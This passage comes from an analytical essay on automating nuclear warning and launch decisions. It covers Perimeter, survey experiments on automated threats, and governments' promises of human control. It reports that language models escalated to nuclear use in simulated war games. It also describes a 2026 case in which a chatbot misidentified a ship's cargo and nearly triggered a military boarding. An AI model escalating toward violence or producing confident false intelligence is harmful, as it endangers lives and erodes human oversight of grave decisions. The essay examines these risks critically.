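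A machine's designers choose its value of L. They could program it not to launch until warheads explode, which would prevent a launch on almost any false alert. For a human, L probably varies with the alert. The few false warnings that pass every check will be the most convincing ones, so the chance that a leader acts on them may be much higher than 2 percent.

A crisis can worsen all three numbers at once. Suppose that one year in twenty is a crisis year with two false alerts, that checks catch only 90 percent of those alerts, and that the leader launches on 20 percent of the rest. Averaged over all years, the human would make one mistaken launch in about 460 years and the machine one in about 50. The human is still safer, but by a factor of nine instead of fifty.

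F and C must also refer to the same kind of alert. If F were the roughly 98 American conferences a year on possible threats to North America, a C of 99 percent would mean that about one a year reached the president, but none did.

### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

On the public record, the Soviet Union came closest to automated launch with Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure retaliation if a nuclear attack killed the leaders or cut them off from their forces. According to a 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had the job of perfecting Perimeter, the system was "partially automatic" and entered combat duty in 1985, so Petrov's alert could not have triggered it.

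The journalist Nicholas Thompson explained how the system works in an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009). In a crisis, someone in the defence ministry has to switch it on. It then checks for evidence of a nuclear strike on Soviet territory. If it finds any, it tries to contact the ministry, and if anyone answers, it shuts itself off. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, its sensors measure radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure.

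Blair (1993) gives the most detailed description of the hardware in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system and checked key details with American officials. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart, which Blair says were part of a test. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that normally prevent lower-level officers from launching missiles. The station could then act by itself. It sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed the order in flight to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which launched and flew to Kamchatka. In a war, such rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and transmit orders directly to the missiles, bypassing their crews.

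The test is good evidence that a radio station could launch a distant missile, but much weaker evidence about who would have decided to send the order in a war. Accounts differ on that question. One of them is *Hitting the Books*, an extract from Imbrie and Buchanan's book *The New Fire*.

| Account | How the system becomes active | After nuclear explosions and a loss of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | The General Staff sends part of the unlock codes | Equipment forms the launch order and transmits it, while a small team carries out mechanical procedures |
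| Schwartz and Horowitz | Someone activates it | Launch authority passes to a lower-level official in a protected bunker |
| Imbrie and Buchanan | It watches for an attack during a crisis | A junior officer in a bunker decides |
| Podvig | The leaders issue the preliminary command | Someone in the chain of command must still assess the situation, with an unknown degree of freedom |

The disagreement is partly about what "automatic" means. Podvig accepts that missiles could leave their silos without any action by local crews, but he regards that as automated communication, which has little to do with an automated decision. In Blair's account, the judgment that a launch is due is also automated. The main dispute is over whether the people in the bunker could refuse.

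A Soviet document supports Podvig. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Podvig published the complaint in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if Perimeter, which went on duty that year, had already been such a system. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the Soviet command system never operated that way. But the document doesn't show how Perimeter worked in later years. Imbrie and Buchanan report that the commander of Russia's missile forces has described Perimeter as improved and still functioning, without giving technical details.

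### How Perimeter differs from firing on an alert

A satellite alert does not trigger a launch in any of these accounts. If Perimeter had been on duty in September 1983, Oko's false alarm would have met none of its conditions, because the leaders had not activated it, nothing had exploded, and the General Staff could still be reached. Imbrie and Buchanan move directly from Petrov's night to Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, and present both as lessons in the danger of automation. But Petrov's case involved a faulty warning, and Perimeter's designers required more than a warning for a launch.

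A false warning could still have brought such a system closer to launching. Frightened leaders might have responded by issuing the preliminary command, which would have activated the reserve command post. A launch would then have depended on the remaining conditions.

Those conditions give less protection if they can fail together. Suppose a system like Perimeter is active 1 percent of the time, its sensors falsely report a nuclear explosion once in ten years, and contact with the leaders happens to be down 1 percent of the time. If these events are independent, they will coincide about once in 100,000 years. But whatever disturbs the sensors may also cut off contact with the leaders. If it does so half the time, the events will coincide about once in 2,000 years. An officer who would refuse to fire in 49 cases out of 50 would bring the rate of false launches back to once in 100,000 years,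 so it matters a great deal whether the people in the bunker have a real choice. Leaders would also be most likely to activate the system during a war, when explosions and broken communications are common.

A launch could also be a terrible mistake even if the sensors had correctly detected an explosion. A Soviet warhead might have gone off by accident, or a third country might have attacked. Radiation and air pressure readings would not have shown who was responsible. Someone would have had to choose the targets beforehand, so the attacker's identity would have been little more than an assumption.

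Perimeter may nevertheless have made a mistaken launch less likely overall. According to Thompson (2009), Yarynich regarded it as a "self-deterrent". Leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would have had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. In the formula, this would lower L for an alert like Petrov's. The benefit depends on leaders having trusted the system, and no public evidence shows how a Soviet leader would have behaved with Perimeter switched on.

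### The case for automated retaliation

Defenders of automated retaliation worry that a surprise attack could kill the people who would order a reply. They argue that an enemy who thinks such an attack would work may be tempted to try it, and that a system able to retaliate without those people removes the temptation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made this case for the United States in a 2019 article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". They argued that America may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*). They were concerned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave leaders too little time to respond.

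Lack of time and the death of the leaders are separate problems that call for different machines. A machine that takes over after the leaders die can wait for explosions, as Perimeter did, which avoids most of the danger that the Petrov episode illustrates. A machine meant to save time is fully exposed to that danger, because it may have to fire before the first explosion, based on sensor warnings.

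The earlier figures imply that replacing the reluctant human with the second design, a machine that fires on every uncaught warning, raises the chance of a mistaken launch by roughly 1 percentage point a year, or slightly less. If a mistaken launch is as bad as a deliberate attack, the machine is worth having only if it reduces the yearly chance of an attack by more than that. A government would have to believe that it could otherwise expect a surprise attack about once a century, and that the machine would prevent nearly all of them. A much smaller reduction would justify a system that waited for explosions.

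The argument is stronger for some countries than for others. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to be more willing to accept risky automation the more they fear losing their ability to retaliate. They add that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them. ChinaTalk introduced its interview with McGuire and Vaddi by saying that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. A country with many missiles hidden at sea can usually count on some surviving, though Imbrie and Buchanan warn that AI may make submarines and mobile launchers easier to find.

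People can also carry out retaliation after their leaders are killed. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation under conditions much like Perimeter's: nuclear explosions on American soil and a loss of contact with national authorities. He called this America's own version of the doomsday machine and wanted the president to revoke it. Delegation gives more people launch authority, which adds risks such as a commander misreading the situation or acting without cause. But it leaves the decision to someone who can refuse, and it provides for retaliation after leaders are killed almost as well as a machine would.

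Even people who want much more AI in nuclear command tend not to support automated launch. At CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, a speaker who favoured AI tools across nearly all of nuclear command, control and communications excluded authority to release weapons without human supervision. Critics also warn that hackers might feed a launch machine false data, or disable it and so prevent the retaliation it was supposed to guarantee. This second risk is a problem for defenders of automated launch, because a state that relied on the machine might have neglected other ways to retaliate.

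### Do automated threats work?

A state might also automate its weapons to make a threat more believable. If carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, the other side has reason to think it is a bluff. Imbrie and Buchanan quote Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, on the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver is watching and has not done the same. An automated launch system would similarly remove a leader's chance to back down.

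Such a system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Belyakov's memorandum therefore proposed notifying the adversary. Perimeter was secret, so it could reassure Soviet leaders but could hardly deter Americans. Yarynich later wondered whether publicising it might deter future enemies.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated threats in three survey experiments, all using a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the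 order.

Participants in the first experiment read explicit statements that Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second experiment omitted those statements because a real system might allow a human override. Members of the public read one version each. The third experiment used the second's wording and showed members of the British Parliament both versions in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
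|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (39.1 percent against 38.5) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (28.2 percent against 26.3) |

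In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9 percent of the others. Among the MPs, automation reduced support for crossing it by about 9 percentage points. Automation did not make the public significantly more hostile to Russia or more supportive of military spending than the ordinary nuclear threat did, so it provoked less backlash against the threatening side than the researchers had predicted.

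*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarized these results by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first sample showed both effects. The second sample found the threats more credible but was not significantly more willing to back down, while the MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their own estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Either explanation is possible, but 117 people is a small sample, and seeing both versions may have drawn the MPs' attention to the difference between them.

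The experiments are reasonable evidence that a government could be tempted to automate a threat, but they cannot show what a cabinet would do in a real crisis, when it might doubt that the system existed or had been switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them.

The imaginary Russian system in these experiments is much closer than Perimeter was to the machine people fear when they tell Petrov's story. It fires when early-warning sensors detect something, without requiring an explosion or a loss of contact, so a false detection would set it off just as a real one would. Raising L to 1 makes the threat more credible but also removes the protection that a hesitant human provides. Schwartz and Horowitz even suggest that some of this danger could help the state making the threat, because fear of an accident might persuade the other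 side to back down.

### Objections that do not depend on false alarms

Several objections to automated launch would be just as strong if Oko had worked perfectly in 1983.

One argument against giving machines launch authority is that a launch is irreversible. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear launch with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Unlike a city hit by a missile, the market recovered. But irreversibility alone does not favour people over machines, since nobody can recall a missile that a president has launched either. It is a reason to demand very strong evidence and to wait as long as possible, and a machine that waited for explosions might do this better than a president with ten minutes to decide. Irreversibility does count against machines when the main argument for using them is speed.

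Another objection concerns accountability. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are optimistic about many uses of AI in nuclear deterrence, wrote in 2021 that "accountable humans" must make the moral judgment to use nuclear weapons. Yarynich, by contrast, presented relieving leaders of this responsibility as a merit of Perimeter. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he said in an article that History News Network ran as *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

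Defenders can rightly answer that people remain responsible for an automated launch, because someone has to design the system, set its conditions and turn it on. But those people make their choices before they know who has attacked, why, or how badly. A leader who decides after an attack can be responsible for launching against a particular enemy on the facts available at the time. This difference matters morally even if a large nuclear war leaves no court or parliament to question anyone.

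The objection with the most practical force is that a leader may rightly decline to retaliate after a true warning. This reason for leaving the decision to a human would hold even if the warning system were perfect. According to Khromov, Soviet leaders might have taken even a single nuclear explosion for an accident and left it unanswered. A leader might also hold back because the attacker had called to apologize, because the attack was limited and a reply would widen it, or because killing millions of people could no longer save anyone. The formula covers only false alerts, so it would not count a machine's launches in these cases.

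Programmers could build some restraint into a machine, such as requiring at least ten explosions before it fired. Writing a rule for judging whether an apology was sincere would be much harder. And a state that wanted the machine to make its threat of retaliation credible would have a reason to leave such exceptions out, since an enemy might exploit them.

On this point the two sides want incompatible things. A government may want its enemy to believe before a war that retaliation is certain, but after an attack it may be better off if it is free to choose. Roger Fisher, an American negotiation expert, illustrated this conflict during the Cold War. According to Imbrie and Buchanan, he proposed placing the nuclear codes in a capsule near an officer's heart. The officer would accompany the president with a large knife, and the president would have to kill the officer to get the codes. One of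 Fisher's friends at the Pentagon objected that the president "might never push the button".

Fisher wanted the president to hesitate, and his friend feared that hesitation would undermine deterrence. The concern was reasonable, but deterrence does not require retaliation to be certain. An attacker would have to be very confident that no surviving leader, officer or submarine crew would respond, and few governments would risk their country on that. The freedom to hold back therefore probably weakens deterrence only slightly for a well-armed state. It could weaken deterrence more for a state with a small arsenal and a few vulnerable leaders.

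### What language models do in war games

War games provide some evidence about how an AI system would use launch authority. The three language models in the simulation that Nazir and Imtiaz describe escalated under pressure. In the introduction to its interview, ChinaTalk assumes that AI systems in simulated war games are "more trigger-happy than humans".

If models do escalate readily, that gives some support to the case for keeping a human in the launch decision, which rests on the hope that a person will hold back more often than a machine. It also casts doubt on a possible compromise, in which a state would replace a fixed launch rule with a model that can weigh the circumstances. Such a model could take an apology into account but might still launch.

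A launch rate from a game is a poor estimate of L, though, because human players also use nuclear weapons more freely in games than governments do in reality. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, whose players were military officers, officials and academics from around the world. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. To learn whether models are more dangerous than people, researchers need to compare them in the same game, with the same information and options. A result for one language model may also not apply to its successor, or to the simple if-then rules that Imbrie and Buchanan attribute to the Dead Hand.

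These games do not test warning assessment, because the players have no sensor readings to evaluate. A model might escalate recklessly when told of an attack but be excellent at recognizing a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds, or it might be cautious about using weapons but accept every alarm it received.

Researchers could measure the two abilities separately. They could give models and experienced officers the same sensor data, some simulating real launches and some simulating false alarms, and record how often each group was right. They could then tell both groups that an attack was confirmed and ask whether to retaliate, in cases including a single stray missile and an attack by an unknown country. The first exercise would help estimate C. The second would help estimate L and show how often each group held back when the warning was true.

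## Does a human launch decision protect much if machines shape the warning?

Researchers can test warning assessment and the launch decision separately, but in a real crisis the assessment may determine the decision. A leader with a few minutes to act cannot examine satellite images or question a radar crew. He hears a summary from the warning system. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, thought this left a leader merely "to endorse the claim of the sensors" and of the communication links that a large attack was under way. Sankaran (2019) quotes the remark in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*.

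The most serious objection to separating the three steps is that a human holding launch authority doesn't offer much protection. If a machine misjudges the warning and the leader has no independent way to check it, he will probably repeat the machine's mistake in good faith.

The leader's dependence is partly deliberate. Sankaran says NORAD weighs the satellite and radar data against intelligence about the political situation, then passes its assessment up the chain of command, so that raw information does not overwhelm senior leaders. Any leader would need such filtering, but each stage also removes evidence he could have used to notice an error. The officers who ended the false alert of November 1979 compared a display with the sensor data behind it, but a president on a conference call would probably have neither in front of him.

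Even if Garwin is right, the leader still has a decision to make. He may hold back because he doubts that the attack is real, or because he believes it is real and does not want to retaliate. Since he depends on the warning system, he has few grounds for doubt, but he may still be reluctant to retaliate. If he has neither doubt nor reluctance, L in the mistaken-launch formula is close to 1, and preventing a mistaken launch depends on the checks made before the warning reaches him.

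### How many minutes are left

According to Sankaran, an enemy missile takes between 8 and 35 minutes to reach its target, depending on its trajectory. Satellites detect the launch within seconds, but governments do not publish how long the later stages take. The table therefore uses round flight times and assumed durations for the other stages, chosen with the American system in mind.

| Stage | Intercontinental missile (minutes) | Submarine missile fired near the coast (minutes) |
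|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection and first alert | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment, including the wait for radar | 10 | 4 |
| Conference and briefing | 3 | 3 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 |
| **Left for the leader's decision** | **11** | **2** |

Eleven minutes is close to some analysts' estimate of less than ten. Two minutes is barely enough to ask a question and hear the answer. If the flight took eight minutes and the stages were the same as in the second column, the order would go out five minutes too late.

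Waiting for radar takes up much of the time in the first column. If officers assessed the attack in two minutes from satellite data alone, the leader would have 19 minutes to decide how to respond to an intercontinental missile and four for the submarine missile. He would have more time but much weaker evidence, and a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds could mislead him.

Software could save some of these minutes. In ChinaTalk's interview, Vaddi said that AI might combine intelligence faster than people do, and that even a few minutes matter a lot. Two minutes saved in the conference and briefing would give the leader 13 minutes instead of 11 in the first case, and four instead of two in the second. The gain is proportionally larger in the second case, where the leader also has less time to question the software.

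The submarine column also overstates the time pressure in one respect. A missile fired from near the coast might reach Washington in 15 minutes or less, but the American missile fields are far inland and would usually have longer. The risk that the president might die before deciding is a reason to have a successor ready, but it does not require anyone to fire within two minutes.

### What three governments plan to do

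Leaders face these deadlines only if they want to fire before warheads land. There is little public evidence on whether they would, and much of it comes from governments that benefit from keeping their enemies uncertain.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon wrote that the United States could launch during an ongoing attack but did not rely on a "launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response, because its forces could withstand a first strike. American officials use that phrase to include launch on warning. In his 2013 guidance, President Obama had already told planners to look for ways to reduce the role of such launches. The claim about surviving a first strike is believable because American submarines at sea are hard to find. A president who waited might lose many of the land-based missiles but could still retaliate.

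Russia's public position points more toward early launch. The doctrine Putin approved in November 2024 still allows nuclear use on reliable data of a ballistic missile attack, and now also on reliable data of a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Neither condition requires an explosion first. Putin went further at the Valdai forum in October 2018. He said Russia would strike once its warning system had established, within seconds, that missiles were heading for its territory. He called this an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike and explained that Russian missiles would go out to meet the incoming ones.

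That is launch on warning, whatever Khromov understood the term to mean in Soviet times. It counts against Podvig's suspicion that the old procedure of waiting for explosions is still in place. But Putin was making a threat, and a threat works better if it sounds automatic. Neither the doctrine nor the speech shows what Russian officers would ask him to approve.

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but a state could fire after detecting an attack and still regard the other side as having gone first. The Pentagon calls this "early warning counterstrike" and believes China is building the ability to do it. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, it wrote that Chinese satellites could reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert could reach a command centre in three to four minutes. It also thought China had probably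 loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields.

The report comes from the Pentagon, a rival's defence ministry, and having a capability doesn't mean China has decided to use it. If the report is right, though, China is changing faster than the other two. It long relied on a small force kept at low readiness, so an immediate launch would have been impractical even if its leaders had believed a false warning. Missiles kept ready in silos remove much of that delay.

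### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. To them the rocket resembled a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea, and the alarm went up the chain of command. The next day Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his nuclear suitcase for the first time. In the popular account, he and his commanders tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could see that it was not heading for Russia.

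The alarm certainly went beyond the first person who received it. It is much less certain that it reached Yeltsin while the rocket was still in the air, given Podvig's doubts about the suitcase story. Yeltsin also had a political reason to appear in control, because his war in Chechnya was going badly. A single rocket in a period of fairly good relations was weak evidence of an attack.

If the popular version is true, the 1995 case is encouraging about leaders but does not refute Garwin. Yeltsin waited, which suggests that an alarm that reached the leader did not lead straight to a launch. But the news that the rocket was flying away would have come from the same warning system that had raised the alarm, so he may have endorsed its first report and then its correction. If the popular version is false, the case provides no evidence about how a leader behaves after a warning, and no other public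 case is much better.

### The Chinese ship

A more recent false assessment involved AI and was much further from nuclear war. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship.

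Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like routine, checked work. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

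The decision in this incident was whether to board a ship, and "nuclear" described its supposed cargo, so there was neither a missile warning nor a nuclear launch decision. It is still a useful case for the objection, because people made every decision and one false assessment still led to planes taking off. Biddle (2026) makes this point in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, noting that the chatbot's error arose under direct human supervision.

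Combining sources can create a false impression of confirmation. Open-source data and intercepted signals are different kinds of evidence, as satellites and radars are. But if one program merges them and draws a conclusion, a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether both sources supported it or the program produced a connection that wasn't in the data.

Much about the episode remains unknown:

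- CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination was not given either.
- Accounts differ on who found the error. Schuler credits officials who reviewed the intelligence, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst. Keating thinks that CNN's report leaves open how anyone found it.
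- The story rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.
- One source thought the report had "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding. Biddle's view that the episode could have led to human extinction requires several more steps, each of which governments could have stopped.

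Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but confirming it would require evidence that the analyst had a chance to notice the mistake and trusted the machine instead. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford, gave Keating a more modest explanation. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

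Officials had time to find this error because ships are slow. They could check the intelligence while the aircraft were on their way and then call off the operation. In the submarine column of the time budget, they would have two minutes for the same review.

Keating also points to a case in which human approval seems to have added little. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, reported that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified supposed Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. They had formal authority to refuse, but the case shows that such authority does little if people almost never use it. The comparison is only rough, because approving targets one after another is very different from deciding once whether to start a nuclear war.

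### What accurate information can do

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin (2026) argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching anything, recommending a strike or intending harm. Ordinary weaknesses of human judgment could lead to war if AI sent leaders more information than they could absorb, some of it false or out of context. This is a broader danger than the false warnings that most of this discussion has assumed to be the problem.

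One such weakness is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. Participants could choose to continue the war or to end it sooner, and spare American troops, with a nuclear strike on a city. In the group told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent, in a separate group told that it would kill 2 million.

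The participants then saw both strikes side by side and reconsidered. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, so the comparison made them notice the difference. But support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent, mostly for the smaller strike, which now looked moderate.

These people had accurate casualty figures, so better information would not have corrected them. This weakens the case for relying on a leader's reluctance, while Garwin's remark did not. A president who has to trust the warning may still be reluctant to kill millions of people, but perhaps less reluctant than we would like to think.

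The experiment differs from a real warning, however. Its participants were members of the public considering whether to use nuclear weapons first in a war that could be won without them, and it did not involve AI. A president who believed missiles were coming might care less about enemy deaths out of anger, or more because the decision was real. The majority also rejected nuclear use every time, even with the comparison that made it look most attractive. The results show that reluctance depends on how the choice is presented, but not that it disappears.

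That matters because AI may eventually help present the choice. Vaddi suggested that it could recommend options to a president, for example by pointing out targets that were unimportant to his aims or that other weapons had already destroyed. Such advice could reduce the destruction. But if adding an extreme option makes a smaller nuclear strike look reasonable, the program that draws up the list can influence the decision even if its warning was correct and a human makes the final choice. People who draw up such lists can have the same influence, and Slovic and Lin worry about a current Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options.

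They also imagine a crisis in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during a military exercise, and a worried official thinks the movement may be preparation for an attack. Something similar happened without AI in November 1983. During the NATO exercise Able Archer, American officers saw evidence that some Soviet forces were going on unusual alert. Leonard Perroots, an Air Force general, recommended against raising American readiness. Sankaran quotes a later review by a presidential advisory board, which judged the decision fortunate but ill-informed, because Perroots did not know how tense the situation had become.

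Perroots had a true report and chose not to act on it, so the assessment did not determine the response. More information might have helped him understand that the Soviet side was frightened, but it might equally have persuaded him that he should match their alert. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* locates the danger in human decisions to go to war, much as Slovic and Lin do.

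### How to loosen the link

A state can make launch decisions less dependent on warning by giving its leaders more time. If it can retaliate after an attack, they do not have to decide before the missiles arrive and can check the warning against whether explosions occur. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan, thought that anyone who promised a totally reliable and safe launch-on-warning posture was a fool. Waiting requires submarines, mobile launchers or command posts that can survive an attack, which a state with a small and vulnerable force may not have. More time is also an incomplete answer to Slovic and Lin, because their participants showed numbing even though nothing suggests they were under time pressure.

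Independent confirmation helps a leader only if it is still independent when it reaches him. Two sensors are of limited use to him if one program combines their data into a single percentage. He would learn more from two short reports by teams that had not seen each other's work, and from being told plainly when they disagreed. Explaining this would take longer, perhaps by a minute or two, which is feasible with an intercontinental missile but nearly impossible with one launched from a nearby submarine.

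Sankaran proposes using AI to make the case against launching. An algorithm trained partly on past false alerts would look for evidence that an alert was false and present it to decision-makers who feared an attack was coming. The idea is attractive because people under pressure tend to look for reasons to believe what they already fear, and a program can search for innocent explanations very quickly.

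An algorithm that looks for innocent explanations of an alert would not always push a leader toward restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that it finds a convincing explanation for 80 percent of the false alerts that reach him and, mistakenly, for 5 percent of real attacks. If he starts at Petrov's 50-50, he should lower his estimate of the chance of a real attack to about 6 percent when the algorithm finds an explanation and raise it to about 83 percent when it doesn't. An algorithm that is good at explaining false alarms therefore makes an unexplained alert more frightening. Engineers could avoid this by having it argue against every alert equally well, but then its arguments would carry no information and leaders would learn to ignore them.

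An enemy might also try to exploit such an adviser by making a real attack look like a familiar malfunction. That risk would not be worth taking merely to speed up a launch, but it is tolerable for a state that can retaliate after an attack, since delaying a launch on bad advice would not leave it defenceless.

Leaders can also change how their options are presented. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* recommends putting "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format, alongside non-nuclear responses. It also recommends checklists, independent challenges and deliberate delays. The page layout would be easy to change, and the survey experiment gives some reason to think it would matter. Deliberate delay is harder to reconcile with launch on warning, because a state that has planned around an eleven-minute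 decision will be tempted to remove the delay.

Judging a warning and deciding to launch are different kinds of decision, even where the first nearly determines the second. Sensors can settle whether missiles are coming, but not whether to kill people in reply. How closely the two decisions are linked varies by state. To establish this, outsiders would need to know whether a state's plans require an explosion before a launch, whether enough of its forces would survive waiting, how many separate routes carry evidence to the leader, and how long leaders take in exercises. For the Soviet Union in 1983, the available evidence suggests a fairly loose link. The United States has described a loose link while keeping the means for a tight one, Russia has described a tight link that it may not practise, and China may be moving from a loose link to a tight one.

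## Which of the steps do official promises of human control cover?

Governments have made several promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. One way to see how much these promises differ is to ask whether each would be broken if a machine took over Petrov's post. The machine would receive the satellite alert, judge whether the attack was real, and report its judgment to the higher command posts without anyone at the satellite centre checking it. The officers at the higher posts and the leaders who decided whether to launch would still be human.

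### What China and the United States affirmed

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first joint statement of its kind by the two countries. Putting a machine in Petrov's place would not violate that statement, because the machine would only advise the people who decide whether to launch.

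The promise does not cover how leaders get their information. Garwin objects that a leader may only be endorsing what the sensors report, but a government accused of breaking the promise could still answer that a human gave the order.

The wording also does not fully cover the launch decision, because it does not specify when the human must decide. A leader who switched on a system like Perimeter and set its conditions could claim to have made the decision in advance. Most people would think this violated the spirit of the statement, but the words do not clearly rule it out.

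### "Informing and executing"

Earlier promises used broader wording. In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. That October, the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

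"Executing" covers the steps after the decision, such as sending the order and firing the missiles. "Informing" covers earlier steps, including warning assessment and attack characterization.

A machine in Petrov's place would probably break this promise, because no human would take part in a judgment meant to inform the country's leaders. A government could reply that humans at higher posts still reviewed the machine's report, or that the work at Petrov's post was not "critical". The second defence fails if Petrov alone prevented a war, but it is easier to make if one accepts Podvig's account of the later checks. Podvig's account is more accurate and makes the promise easier to escape, which is a good reason to ask governments which actions they count as critical.

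The promises of human control cannot cover every action, because computers were already processing warning data automatically. If all such processing counted as critical, the three governments would have been breaking their promise when they made it. Human control must become required at some point between a computer raising an alert and a leader hearing about it, but the promise's wording does not specify where.

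In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence also made a narrower promise, to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. A machine could take over Petrov's job of assessing warnings without breaking this promise, though doing so would probably break the joint promise Britain made a month later.

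The United States has used the broad formula inconsistently. It appeared in the American declaration on responsible military AI of February 2023, but not in the version that other states joined that November. In October 2024, a White House framework on AI in national security barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Three weeks later, Biden and Xi agreed on the much narrower sentence. The most likely explanation is that China would not accept a broader one.

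It is less clear whether the United States still holds to the broad version. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), Resolution 80/23, attributes the broad version only to France and Britain, as their long-standing policy, and the narrow version to the United States and China. The drafters may simply have used the most recent American statement. The resolution does not show that the Trump administration has abandoned the 2022 promise, but that promise came from a posture review, which does not bind later presidents.

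### What Congress has written

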